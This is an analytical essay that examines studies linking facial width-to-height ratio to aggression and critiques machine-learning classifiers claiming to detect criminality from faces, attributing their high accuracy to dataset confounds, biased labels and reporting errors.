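The sample had only 163 men. If the four groups were similar in size, each had about forty members, and a comparison between two of them would miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations more often than it would detect it. A correlation of 0.1 would correspond to a difference of only about 0.2 standard deviations. The Mexican data are therefore strong evidence against a distinct criminal face, with cheekbones that set killers apart, but they cannot rule out a weak tendency. The same is true of Galton's composites. The groups also reflect only what courts decided.

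### National leaders

Miller (2026), in *Looks that kill*, measured the faces of over 1,700 leaders of 174 countries between 1947 and 2010 and compared their ratios with military records. Leaders with higher ratios were significantly more likely to initiate a conflict, particularly early in their time in office. Dolan (2026), in *One measurable feature of a leader's face*, a news report on the study, puts the number of leaders at 1,761 and describes the wide-faced ones as "slightly more likely" to start military action. "Slightly" is more informative than "significantly" here, because with so many leaders even a weak tendency can be statistically significant.

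The sample is large and the outcome is a real decision with terrible consequences, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from a computer game played by 37 students. But average ratios vary between populations, and countries also differ in how many neighbours they might fight. Age and weight both change the ratio, and a younger or heavier leader may differ in temperament or position for reasons unrelated to bone structure. Before attributing the conflicts to disposition, one would want to see the pattern among successive leaders of the same country, with age and weight held constant.

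Portraits of powerful people are hard to interpret because someone chose them. In *Facial width-to-height ratio differs by social rank*, Hahn, Winter and colleagues (2017) found high ratios in published portraits of chief executives, heads of large charities and campaigning organisations, and popes. Among the executives, higher ratios went with larger company donations to good causes. Broad-faced men may be more likely to gain high positions, or men in those positions may pose with their chins raised, which could increase the measured ratio. Hahn and colleagues use the term "displayed" ratio, which allows for either explanation.

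Studies have linked the facial width-to-height ratio to both cheating and charity, to prejudice and cooperation with one's own group, and to bargaining skill and company profits. A theory about dominance can explain all of these after the fact. Lombroso's theory was similarly flexible, attributing some features to atavism and the rest to epilepsy. When researchers can choose among dozens of outcomes and five definitions of height, some correlations will appear by chance, as Hooton's finding that bootleggers had broad noses probably did.

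### Looking aggressive and being aggressive

The ratio correlates much more strongly with how aggressive a man looks than with how aggressively he behaves. *Facing Aggression* (Geniole, Keyes and colleagues, 2012) showed 20 observers photographs of 24 men from Carré and McCormick's experiment and asked them to rate how aggressive each man would be if provoked. The ratio correlated at 0.71 with the average rating. It correlated at 0.31 with the same men's behaviour in the game, which was not statistically significant in so small a group. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratio accounts for about 50 per cent of the variation in the ratings and 10 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

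The comparison is slightly biased towards impressions over behaviour, because averaging over 20 observers smooths out their individual quirks, while the men played the game only once, and one forty-minute session is a noisy measure of temper. The photographs were also cropped and greyscale, with hair hidden, so the observers had little except facial structure to judge by. The effect on impressions is smaller in more natural conditions. When Summersby and colleagues asked 121 students to rate 1,893 passport photographs of people with especially high or low ratios, the wide-faced men scored only 0.19 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the wide-faced women 0.26 points higher.

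In Carré and McCormick's experiment, women's ratios had no connection with their behaviour. Yet observers rated wide-faced women as more aggressive, both in the passport photographs and in the study by Geniole and colleagues, where the correlation was 0.40. People evidently use the cue even where there is no evidence that it works. One possible reason, which Carré and McCormick noticed, is that an angry person has a lowered brow and a raised lip, and a broad face at rest looks slightly similar.

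Geniole and colleagues' observers were highly consistent with each other, but people who share a mistaken rule will make the same mistakes, so agreement between observers is no evidence that they are right. A computer trained on their ratings would learn the same rule and predict with some accuracy which faces people find threatening.

People's expectations based on a face can also produce the behaviour they expect. Haselhuhn and colleagues describe this as one of two explanations for the correlation. If others give way to a broad-faced boy because they expect trouble from him, he may learn that being pushy works. The link between face and conduct would then be real, but it would come from how people treated him rather than from his hormones, and it could disappear in a society with different expectations. Strangers also react to faces in court, which matters for any study that relies on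 convictions.

### What a correlation of 0.1 is worth

If the meta-analysis is right that the correlation between the ratio and aggression among men is about 0.1, the ratio accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in men's aggression (0.1 squared). Predicting each man's aggression from his ratio would produce errors only about half a per cent smaller, on average, than guessing the average for every man.

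The correlation can be expressed as the chance of correctly guessing which of two randomly chosen men is more aggressive by picking the one with the higher facial width-to-height ratio. If both measures are normally distributed, this chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.1 gives 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing at random.

The figure is a little higher when the outcome is a label, such as "violent" or "not violent", and each label applies to half of the men. A correlation of 0.1 then means that the average ratios of the two groups differ by about 0.2 of a standard deviation. If one man is picked at random from each group, the violent man will have the higher ratio about 56 per cent of the time. Computer scientists call this probability the AUC and use it to judge classifiers. Here it is 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is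 perfect. A program that labelled the men one at a time, using the best possible cut-off, would label 54 per cent of them correctly.

The same arithmetic applied to the main results gives these figures:

| Result | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Picking the more aggressive of two men | Picking the labelled man, if half have the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies outside the laboratory, Haselhuhn and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.8% | 53% | 55% |
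| All studies, Haselhuhn and colleagues | 0.11 | 1.2% | 54% | 56% |
| Laboratory studies, Haselhuhn and colleagues | 0.21 | 4.4% | 57% | 62% |
| Professional hockey, Carré and McCormick | 0.30 | 9% | 60% | 67% |
| Male students, Carré and McCormick | 0.38 | 14% | 62% | 72% |

The figures in the last column assume an even split between the groups. When a label is rare, the same correlation implies a much wider gap between them. If only one man in a hundred had the label, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that the groups were one standard deviation apart, and the guess would be right about 76 per cent of the time. A correlation from one population therefore cannot be converted directly into an accuracy for another, and readers need to know what share of the sample had the label to interpret either figure.

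A weak correlation can still be useful to an insurer, say, who makes very large numbers of decisions and cares only about the average, but it is almost useless for judging one person. Even 0.1 is a generous estimate here, since the largest samples have mostly given smaller figures and body weight may explain part of what is left. Cheekbone width therefore cannot explain how a program could separate convicts from other men with 80 or 90 per cent accuracy in a set of photographs divided evenly between the two groups.

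## Classifiers trained to tell convicted people from others by face

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, released in November 2016, Wu and Zhang gave four learning programs whole faces rather than cheekbone measurements. The best program put about nine in ten men into the right group. The Register's *AI can now tell if you're a criminal or not* (2016) noted that month that the paper was a preprint, meaning it was posted online without waiting for a journal to review it. Wu and Zhang later replied to their critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), which reprints the original paper after the reply.

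They wrote that they had expected modern tools to refute physiognomy. They reasoned that if faces reveal character at all, criminals should be among the easiest people to pick out, so a low success rate would show that the idea was wrong. That reasoning is sound, but a high success rate supports physiognomy only if the two sets of pictures differ in nothing except the men's faces.

### The photographs and the labels

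Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair, scars or other marks. They labelled 1,126 of the men as non-criminals and took their pictures from the internet with a web crawler. These men included waiters, construction workers, drivers, estate agents, doctors, lawyers and professors, and about half had university degrees. Wu and Zhang later explained that most of these pictures were official portraits that organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken for their websites.

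The other 730 men were the "criminals". China's Ministry of Public Security and several provincial departments had published 330 of their photographs in wanted notices, and a city police department supplied the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang stress that these were ordinary identity photographs, not mugshots. They describe all 730 men as "convicted", but a wanted notice shows only that the police suspect a man, so the word may be wrong for up to 45 per cent of the group.

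Their breakdown by offence also contains an error. They count 235 men with violent crimes and a "remaining" 536 with non-violent ones such as theft, fraud and forgery, which makes 771, or 41 more than their total of 730. If the first figure is right, the second should be 495. The programs never used the type of offence, so the error does not affect the accuracy figures, but it casts some doubt on the record-keeping.

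Criminals made up 39 per cent of the sample, although Wu and Zhang describe them as half or nearly half. A program that labelled every man a non-criminal would be right 60.7 per cent of the time, so the baseline for judging a classifier's accuracy is about 61 per cent rather than 50.

Wu and Zhang call their photographs "controlled for race, gender, age and facial expression". For age, this means only that every man was between 18 and 55, so one group could still be much older than the other on average. They had no information about income or class, and they conceded in their reply that accuracy would probably fall if they could hold those constant.

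### Four programs and 130 experiments

Before training, Wu and Zhang cut out the face and upper neck, removed the background, and aligned and resized each picture to 80 by 80 pixels. They converted the pictures to greyscale and adjusted them so that all had the same overall mix of light and dark. They also used software to remove faint traces of image compression.

They then trained four kinds of classifier. Logistic regression multiplies each facial feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The K-nearest-neighbours method gives a new face the most common label among the training faces most similar to it. A support vector machine separates the two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A convolutional neural network works directly from the pixels, passing small filters over the image. Training adjusts these filters until they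 detect patterns that help distinguish the groups. For the network, Wu and Zhang used the design of AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition program, and retrained every layer on their photographs.

The first three methods need someone to turn each picture into a list of features. Wu and Zhang tried the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, a compressed description of the parts of the face, counts of small texture patterns, and all three together. They tested each of the three methods with each of these four sets of features, plus the network, for a total of thirteen combinations.

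They tested each combination with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the photographs into ten parts of about 186, trained the program on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They ran this procedure ten times for each combination, with different random divisions, which made 130 experiments in all, and averaged the results.

The neural network classified 89.5 per cent of the 1,856 men correctly. Its AUC was 0.954, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.930 for the support vector machine, 0.884 for K-nearest neighbours and 0.867 for logistic regression.

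These figures are extraordinarily high for a study of human behaviour. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with similar spreads, an AUC of 0.954 in this sample corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 between score and label. The facial width-to-height ratio has, at best, a correlation of about 0.1 with aggression. Either the rest of the face holds far more information about crime than its proportions do, or the programs relied on some other difference between the two sets of pictures.

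### How Wu and Zhang checked their result

A neural network like AlexNet has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, and this one learned from fewer than 2,000 pictures. That creates a risk of overfitting, where a program memorises its examples and then does badly on new ones. Wu and Zhang tested for this by giving the same faces random labels and rerunning all the experiments. Average accuracy fell to 48 per cent. Random labels gave similar results on three other collections of 1,500 photographs, of Chinese women, white men and white women. Wu and Zhang concluded that overfitting could not explain their original result.

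Wu and Zhang were probably right that their programs had not overfitted, but their test with random labels does not show this. A program that had memorised every training face would also score about 50 per cent on new faces with random labels, because those labels contain nothing to predict. Their actual safeguard against overfitting was testing each program on photographs it had not seen.

Random labels also cannot show that the difference is in the men rather than in the photographs. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the shape of the face, but it also breaks any link to how someone took or processed the picture. Wu and Zhang wrote that the jump in accuracy with the true labels "can only be explained by intrinsic separability" of the two sets, which is true of the two sets of photographs.

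They tested one such possibility, that each camera leaves a faint signature in its pictures. To mask any signature, they added random speckle to the photographs and repeated the experiments. At the heavier of two noise levels, the network's accuracy fell from 89.5 to 76.9 per cent and the support vector machine's from 89.0 to 73.1, both still well above 61 per cent. The lost accuracy must have depended on fine detail, but the test cannot show whether that detail came from the skin or the image file.

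The results from landmark positions alone are more interesting, because they do not carry a camera's signature. Logistic regression using these positions was right 83.7 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang added noise, its accuracy fell to 77.5 per cent and the share of the criminal group it missed rose from 26 to 37 per cent, so their description of "no material changes" is too generous. Still, the geometry of the faces, as photographed, did differ between the groups. This does not establish a difference in anatomy, because expression, pose and distance from the lens all move landmarks.

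As a final check, Wu and Zhang photographed ten male students four times each in different surroundings. The classifiers gave consistent answers more than 83 per cent of the time, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Wu and Zhang do not mention how many of the students the classifiers labelled as criminals, which would have been more useful to know.

### Lips, eyes and the angle of the mouth

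Wu and Zhang used a separate feature-selection program to find which parts of the face differed most between the two groups. It selected the areas around the inner eye corners, the mouth and the groove above the upper lip. From these areas they defined three measurements: the curvature of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and the angle between two lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. On average, the men in the criminal group had a more curved upper lip, eyes slightly closer together and a narrower angle. The Register described these differences as "a small mouth, fat lips, close-set eyes", though a curved lip is not necessarily a fat one, and the angle can be narrower because the mouth is farther from the nose, not because it is smaller.

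Two of the three measurements describe the mouth, which is soft tissue and moves, and the third is the distance between the eyes. None uses the outer edge of the cheekbone, so none measures the cheekbones or the facial width-to-height ratio. The result therefore does not support Lombroso's claim about high cheekbones or the theory that broad-faced men are aggressive. Goring had also measured the distance between the eyes and found no connection with imprisonment.

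Wu and Zhang rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1. Their averages do not match the percentages in their text, where they have swapped the figures for the lip and the angle:

| Measurement | Criminal average | Non-criminal average | Difference worked out from the averages | Difference in Wu and Zhang's text | AUC if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-lip curvature | 0.5809 | 0.4855 | 19.6% larger | 23.4% larger | 0.68 |
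| Distance between inner eye corners | 0.3887 | 0.4118 | 5.6% smaller | 5.6% smaller | 0.55 |
| Angle from nose tip to mouth corners | 0.2955 | 0.3860 | 23.4% smaller | 19.6% smaller | 0.69 |

Even with the two figures swapped back, the percentages do not describe the angles themselves, because they were calculated from rescaled values. If the narrowest angle in the sample were 60 degrees and the widest 100, these would become 0 and 1, and the averages of 0.2955 and 0.3860 would stand for about 71.8 and 75.4 degrees. The criminal group's average angle would then be about 5 per cent smaller, not 23 per cent, and a different range would give a different percentage. The claim that criminals have an angle "19.6 per cent smaller" therefore uses a figure that belongs to another measurement and treats a difference in rescaled values as a difference in angle.

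The overlap between the groups is a better guide. The last column is calculated from Wu and Zhang's averages and variances, assuming the measurements are normally distributed. Given one man from each group, picking the one with the narrower angle would identify the man from the criminal group about 69 times in 100. The distance between the eyes is close to useless. If the three measurements were independent, the best combination of them would have an AUC of about 0.76, far below the network's 0.954. The network must have been using much more than these three features, and Wu and Zhang's analysis does not identify what else it used.

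Their later reply contains another inconsistency. They give the network's true positive rate as 89 per cent and its false positive rate as 7 per cent. With 730 criminals and 1,126 others, those rates imply an overall accuracy of 91.4 per cent, not the reported 89.5. They may have given the overall accuracy in place of the true positive rate.

### The claim that criminal faces vary more

Wu and Zhang also averaged the faces in each group, as Galton had done, and got two composites that were hard to tell apart. To explain how programs could still separate the groups, they said that criminals' faces differ from one another more than other people's do. They considered this the most important discovery of their research.

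Wu and Zhang treated each photograph as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel. Faces fill only a small part of that space, a smooth, possibly curved region called a manifold, because most combinations of pixels do not look like a face. They linked each face to the ones most similar to it and measured the distance between any two faces along the shortest chain of links. The average distance was largest between two criminals, smaller between a criminal and a non-criminal, and smallest between two non-criminals. They inferred that the non-criminal faces form a compact core with the criminal faces in a layer around it, and proposed a "law of normality" for the faces of law-abiding people.

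The ordering of the distances is evidence that the criminal group is more varied, but not that the two groups form separate layers. Any two clouds of points with the same centre and different spreads will produce the same ordering, even if they overlap so heavily that nobody could tell which cloud a point came from. The three facial measurements also vary more in the criminal group, with standard deviations 14 to 19 per cent larger.

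Wu and Zhang think criminals' faces vary more because criminals have more unusual characters and circumstances than law-abiding citizens, who have much in common. But a "law" about ordinary faces requires a sample of ordinary people, and the non-criminals were men with a formal portrait on a website, while the photographs of criminals came from a ministry, several provinces and a city police force. Men with such portraits may well be more alike than the law-abiding public as a whole, just as Hooton's firemen were sturdier than the average civilian.

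Wu and Zhang conclude that a typical criminal face "simply does not exist". Galton had described his convicts in much the same way. Wu and Zhang sorted the criminal faces into four subtypes and the others into three, made a composite of each, and asked 50 Chinese students which of the seven looked more like criminals. They report that the students' answers fitted the labels. This finding concerns how the composites looked to strangers, and is compatible with a difference in expression as well as one in character.

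In their reply, Wu and Zhang wrote that their only motive had been to learn whether machines could acquire human-like first impressions of faces. Their experiment was poorly suited to that question because they labeled the photographs using police and court records instead of people's impressions of them. They now called this choice "a serious oversight" and opposed any practical use of their method. In the original paper, however, they had concluded that such programs "are able to make reliable inference on criminality", and other researchers took up that claim.

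### Hashemi and Hall's 97 per cent

*Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, published in the *Journal of Big Data* in 2020, reported an even higher accuracy of 97 per cent for a convolutional network. Hashemi and Hall had trained neural networks on 10,000 faces, half of them labelled criminal. They withdrew the article the same year (Hashemi and Hall, 2020, *Retraction Note*).

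*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) examines the data Hashemi and Hall used. The 5,000 faces labelled criminal were mugshots from a collection of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The other 5,000 faces came from five collections that researchers had assembled for unrelated work on faces. Hashemi and Hall cropped the pictures to the face, converted the colour ones to greyscale and resized them all to 128 by 128 pixels. American police take mugshots when they arrest people, so the label recorded an arrest and not necessarily a conviction.

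Men made up 96 per cent of the criminal set and 75 per cent of the non-criminal set, so a program that went by sex alone would have been right about 61 per cent of the time. Hashemi and Hall retrained the networks on men only, and accuracy hardly changed. This ruled out sex as a confounder, but the mugshots and the other pictures still came from different sources. Hashemi and Hall acknowledged this and warned against assuming that the 97 per cent accuracy would carry over to other photographs, yet they also called it "a clear indicator" that criminals and non-criminals can be told apart by their faces.

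Hashemi and Hall reported 5,000 front-view faces from the agency's mugshot collection, but the agency's web page lists only 3,248 mugshots of 1,573 people. Bowyer and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and could not account for it. It matters because the collection contains several pictures of some people. If the same man appears in both the training and the test photographs, a network can classify him correctly by recognising him, without having learned anything about criminals in general.

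Hashemi and Hall said they retracted the article because they had not asked their ethics committee for approval before doing a study with human biometric data. They gave none of the problems above as a reason. Their ground for retraction was proper, but it left the 97 per cent result without formal correction. Some later authors cited the result, marked it as retracted and still treated it as a finding.

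### The Harrisburg announcement

In May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict whether someone was likely to become a criminal. Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be* (2020) reproduces part of the press release. The developers were Jonathan Korn, a doctoral student who had served in the New York police, and two professors, Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian. The university claimed "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias" and presented the software as a tool for the police. MyJoyOnline's *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias* quotes Korn as expecting "a significant advantage for law-enforcement agencies".

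An accuracy of 80 per cent means little unless we know what share of the faces in the test belonged to criminals. If four out of five belonged to non-criminals, a program could reach 80 per cent by labelling every face non-criminal. The announcement also alternated between claiming that the software could tell if someone "is a criminal" and claiming that it could tell if someone was going to be one. Testing the second claim would require photographs of people who had not yet offended and years of follow-up to see who did. Wu and Zhang had at least described their data and made no claims about the future conduct of the men in it.

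"No racial bias" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the program made mistakes equally often for people of different races. A developer can check this against the labels, but the check cannot show that the labels were fair. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a program that reproduces the arrests perfectly will make no errors for either group and still reproduce the disparity. Wu and Zhang had made the broader claim that an algorithm has "no biases whatsoever", and The Intercept's *Troubling study says artificial intelligence can predict who will be criminals* (2016) objected that being a computer does not make a system free of racism.

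The university took down the press release at the request of the faculty involved. According to Bowyer and colleagues, it put up a statement in its place saying that the faculty were updating the paper "to address concerns raised". Springer Nature apparently already planned to include the paper in a forthcoming book, as Hao reported in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms*. The publisher's *Journal of Big Data* had carried Hashemi and Hall's article.

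The Coalition for Critical Technology organised an open letter against publication. Genetic Literacy Project's *Race science?* dates the letter to 23 June 2020 and reports more than 1,000 signatures from machine-learning researchers, sociologists, historians and ethicists. MyJoyOnline later put the number at 1,700. According to a news report on Vulners, the signatories wanted Springer to withdraw its offer to publish, condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and acknowledge its past role in encouraging such work. They also asked all other publishers to refuse similar studies.

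Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality* quotes the signatories' argument that "the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased". This objection would apply to any program trained on arrests or convictions, however good the photographs, and it depends on evidence about policing and courts, not on anything in the Harrisburg paper. Springer Nature confirmed on Twitter that it would not publish the paper. This kept the claim out of a book, but as with the retraction, nobody had tested the claim in public.

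### Later papers and the missing cheekbones

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, describe a 2020 program by Kabir and colleagues that sorted faces as normal, drug-addicted, autistic or criminal. Kabir and colleagues reported 89.5 per cent accuracy, but they had gathered the pictures from the web and did not explain how they labelled them. Andrews and colleagues suspect that the labels were search terms, in which case the "criminal" pictures would be mostly mugshots. All the example faces in the autistic category belonged to people with chromosomal disorders, which are distinct from autism, so the program evidently scored almost 90 per cent with some labels that were wrong.

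*Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection* (Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a cheekbone test. It begins by warning that poverty, ethnicity or chance can make facial features and crime appear connected. To address this, the researchers cut each face into pieces and trained the programs on the pieces as well as on the whole face. One category of piece covered the area under the eye and the cheekbone, and others covered the ear, the nose, and the mouth and chin. The criminals were prisoners from an Illinois Department of Corrections dataset, and the non-criminals came from a face collection that two other researchers had used for image analysis.

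Dividing each face image into pieces does not solve the problem that Alshahrani and colleagues identified. If the prisoners are poorer than the comparison group, or were photographed with a different camera, every piece may carry traces of that difference. Dividing the images also creates a risk that parts of one man's face end up in both the training and the test data.

They report a best accuracy of 93 per cent for two versions of YOLO, a fast image-recognition program, using a set of 500 labelled images. This is the share of images for which the program got both the part of the face and the criminal label right, so it is not directly comparable with Wu and Zhang's 89.5 per cent, which is a share of men. The cheekbone pieces were among the harder ones, averaging 90 per cent in the longer training run, compared with 95 per cent for the nose and mouth. They conclude that all three of their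 models exceeded 90 per cent, but in their own results the third model, VGG-16, reached 84.

Alshahrani and colleagues' review of earlier work shows how the idea of detecting criminality from faces persists despite criticism. They list Hashemi and Hall's article as retracted but summarise its results without explaining why Hashemi and Hall withdrew it. They also cite Bowyer and colleagues, who had argued that attempts to build automated systems for detecting criminal tendencies are "necessarily doomed to fail", as having demonstrated the potential of such systems.

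Alshahrani and colleagues also describe a study by James and colleagues, published in March 2024, which reported 90.6 per cent accuracy on its training images. This is weak evidence, since a program can do well on images it has already seen by memorising them. The 7,070 images came from FER2013, a collection for training programs to recognise facial expressions, which is labelled by emotion and not by crime. *Felon prediction with CNN variants*, an undated project at the University of Houston, reported 73.9 per cent with another standard network. *Criminal emotion detection framework using convolutional neural network for public safety* (Raval, Jadav and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related topic, the detection of "criminal emotion", which concerns expressions and not the structure of the face.

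None of these researchers, from Wu and Zhang onwards, reports using the facial width-to-height ratio or a cheekbone measurement as a classifier input. James and colleagues list face shape among six features, but Alshahrani and colleagues do not mention the ratio in their summary of that work. The cheekbone pieces in the 2024 experiment were patches of pixels. Work of this kind is scattered across many small journals, so an exception may exist. A network working from pixels could also respond to face width without anyone measuring it, but none of these researchers has shown that one did.

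Calculating the ratio would not have been difficult. In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, a study of whether a network could predict the politics of Danish political candidates, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) used free software to calculate the ratio for the male candidates, and it averaged 1.96. The closest thing to a test of the ratio on prisoners is still the Mexico City comparison by Gómez-Valdés and colleagues, which did not use a classifier.

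## How differences between photographs produce high accuracy

A classifier can reach 90 per cent accuracy on "criminality" without detecting anything about crime. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 photographs of convicted men from police files and 1,000 photographs of other men from company websites. The police pictures are slightly darker, and a classifier that uses brightness can tell the two sources apart nine times in ten. Every police picture has the label "criminal" and every website picture has the label "non-criminal", so the classifier also gets the label right nine times in ten. The source is a confounder because it affects how the picture looks and determines the label.

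Testing the program on new photographs does not reveal the problem if they come from the same two places. Mixing the sources does. Suppose the program recognises the source with accuracy *a*, and a share *q* of the photographs come from the usual source for their label. If its mistakes are equally common for both sources, then:

accuracy on the label = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

When the sources and labels match completely, *q* is 1 and the accuracy is *a*, or 90 per cent. If a tenth of each group came from the other source, accuracy would fall to 82 per cent. If each source supplied equal numbers of criminals and non-criminals, it would fall to 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

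Andrews and colleagues accept that high accuracy on unseen pictures is evidence of a real pattern in the data. They object to researchers choosing one explanation for the pattern without ruling out the others.

### How easily programs recognise a source

In 2011, the computer scientists Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained classifiers to identify which research collection an image came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset", and the classifiers did surprisingly well. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three large and varied collections of web images. Their network chose the right collection for 84.7 per cent of new images, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4 per cent, although they could browse the labelled examples for as long as they liked. Researchers who see no difference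 between two groups of photographs therefore can't assume that a program will find none.

AlexNet, the network design that Wu and Zhang used, scored 77.8 per cent in the same experiment after training on a million images from each collection. Liu and He's main network scored between 43 and 72 per cent when it trained on only 10,000 from each, depending on how they varied the images during training. A program might therefore not be able to learn to recognise sources from only about 2,000 faces.

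Bowyer and colleagues showed that differences between photographs could produce high accuracy. They took 1,721 mugshots from the government collection that Hashemi and Hall had used and 1,721 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of web photographs. They described each picture by counting the directions of the edges in small squares, and trained a support vector machine on 60 per cent of the pictures, about 2,065. This fairly simple program correctly classified 95.86 per cent of the rest, close to Hashemi and Hall's 97 per cent.

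That figure alone doesn't prove that the program ignored the faces, since the two collections contain different people as well as different kinds of photograph. Bowyer and colleagues then ran the program on 689 portraits from FERET, a third research collection, whose subjects they expected to have few or no convictions. It labelled 63 per cent of them criminal, whereas a program that could detect criminals should have labelled almost none. FERET portraits are posed, as mugshots are, which may be why the program labelled so many of them criminal.

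### What differed in the published datasets

Bowyer and colleagues also searched the descriptions of the data for differences that matched the labels completely, and found several in Hashemi and Hall's study. The mugshots were printed photographs digitised with a single model of Kodak camera, while the other pictures were direct photographs of people, taken with various cameras. A camera's sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise that forensic analysts use to identify the device. The mugshots were PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly, and the others were JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail. The mugshots had always been greyscale, whereas Hashemi and Hall converted the others from colour.

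The sizes of the pictures are another possible cue. The cropped mugshots were 238 to 813 pixels wide, so Hashemi and Hall had to shrink all of them to the standard 128 pixels. The other faces were as small as 87 pixels wide, so Hashemi and Hall had to enlarge the smallest ones, which makes them blurrier.

File format has misled researchers who study the detection of AI-generated images. Detectors often learn from real photographs stored as JPEGs and generated pictures stored as PNGs. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) tested such detectors on uncompressed photographs of real faces. The more the researchers compressed these photographs, the more often the detectors correctly classified them as real, which showed that the detectors were partly responding to compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that the same mismatch could still make heavy compression appear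 to help a detector.

Wu and Zhang used more uniform photographs and did more to remove differences between them. The table lists the possible cues in both datasets.

| Possible cue | Hashemi and Hall | Wu and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | One model digitised all the mugshots; various cameras took the other pictures | Various cameras; no comparison of the two groups |
| Printing and digitising | All the mugshots and none of the others | Not reported |
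| Compression | PNG for mugshots, JPEG for the others | High-quality JPEG for both; software then reduced the traces |
| Conversion to greyscale | Only the non-criminal pictures | Same method for all colour pictures |
| Lighting | Differed between the groups | Described as uniform and frontal; overall tones then matched |
| Pose and distance | Angle and distance differed | Frontal and aligned; distance not reported |
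| Expression | Nominally neutral in both groups | Disputed |
| Clothing at the edge | Not reported; pictures cropped to the face | Collars differed in the published examples; pictures cropped to the face and upper neck |

A cue may have been present in Wu and Zhang's photographs even if its entry for them is blank or reassuring. Bowyer and colleagues point out that any consistent difference between the identity photographs from the police and those from the web, even one that nobody has thought to list, would match the labels completely.

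Hashemi and Hall mentioned that the camera, lighting, angle, distance, background and resolution differed between their groups, but thought that these differences "might have slightly contributed" to the result. Bowyer and colleagues consider it "infinitely more likely" that such differences were all the network used. Their evidence does not establish this, because they did not test which cues Hashemi and Hall's network relied on, but it does show that differences between the photographs could account for the 97 per cent accuracy on their own.

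Using more sources does not solve the problem unless the same source supplies both groups. For *Pre-Trained Language Transformers are Universal Image Classifiers*, Goel, Sulaiman and colleagues (2022) collected photographs of arrested or wanted people from nine sources, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, and photographs of "non-criminals" from two research collections. They thought that using so many sources would reduce bias, but in the final data the website The Smoking Gun supplied 80 per cent of the criminal pictures, and one collection of American adult faces supplied 98 per cent of the non-criminal ones. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.99. They had cropped every face to an ellipse and converted the pictures to greyscale PNG files, but converting a JPEG to a PNG does not restore the detail that compression removed.

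Goel and colleagues also encrypted the pictures so that people could no longer recognise a face in them. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.98. This is consistent with the classifier recognising sources, but does not prove it, because encryption by a fixed rule may preserve facial information that a program can use.

### Smiles, collars and cameras

In 2017, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov criticized Wu and Zhang's study in *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, pointing out the smiles and white-collared shirts in the non-criminal examples. Wu and Zhang had published only three examples from each group, so these differences might have been a coincidence.

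Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course on misleading claims, develops the argument about smiles. Smiling straightens the upper lip and moves the corners of the mouth apart, which widens the angle between the lines joining them to the tip of the nose. Wu and Zhang reported narrower angles and more curved upper lips among the criminals, as one would expect if the non-criminals were smiling more. The case study also finds a frown in the composite pictures of criminals and a smile in those of non-criminals. The composites are better evidence than six photographs because they average all the faces in each group.

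Smiling doesn't explain why the criminals' eyes were slightly closer together, although eye distance was the weakest of Wu and Zhang's three measurements for telling the groups apart. It is harder to judge how much of the network's 89.5 per cent accuracy came from expression, because smiling also lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes, and the network could have used those changes.

Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for expressions such as smiling and sadness, though not for "faint micro-expressions" such as looking relaxed or strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the non-criminal composites, even when prompted, and found those faces only "somewhat more relaxed". Wu and Zhang suggested that Western critics might read the faces differently for cultural reasons. That may be true, but a relaxed look is also an expression. If one group looked more relaxed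 than the other, a classifier could separate them without using any permanent feature of the face.

The men's expressions might have differed because the photographs had different purposes. Most of the non-criminal pictures were official portraits for websites, which people choose so that the subject makes a good impression. The criminals' pictures were government identity photographs, which are not meant to do that.

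Wu and Zhang answered the objection about collars by saying that they had cropped out the faces before training and printed the complete portraits only as illustrations. This is a good answer about the collars themselves. According to the original paper, the crop included the upper neck, so the edge of a high collar might have remained in some pictures, but there is no evidence that this happened often enough to matter.

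The collars raised a more serious problem. Wu and Zhang had not controlled for the men's socio-economic status, for which they apologised. Cropping a photograph removes the shirt but not any traces of poverty or outdoor work in the skin, the teeth or the fullness of the face. If the convicted men were poorer than the men on the websites, a program could use those traces to tell the two groups apart, even if one photographer had taken all the pictures.

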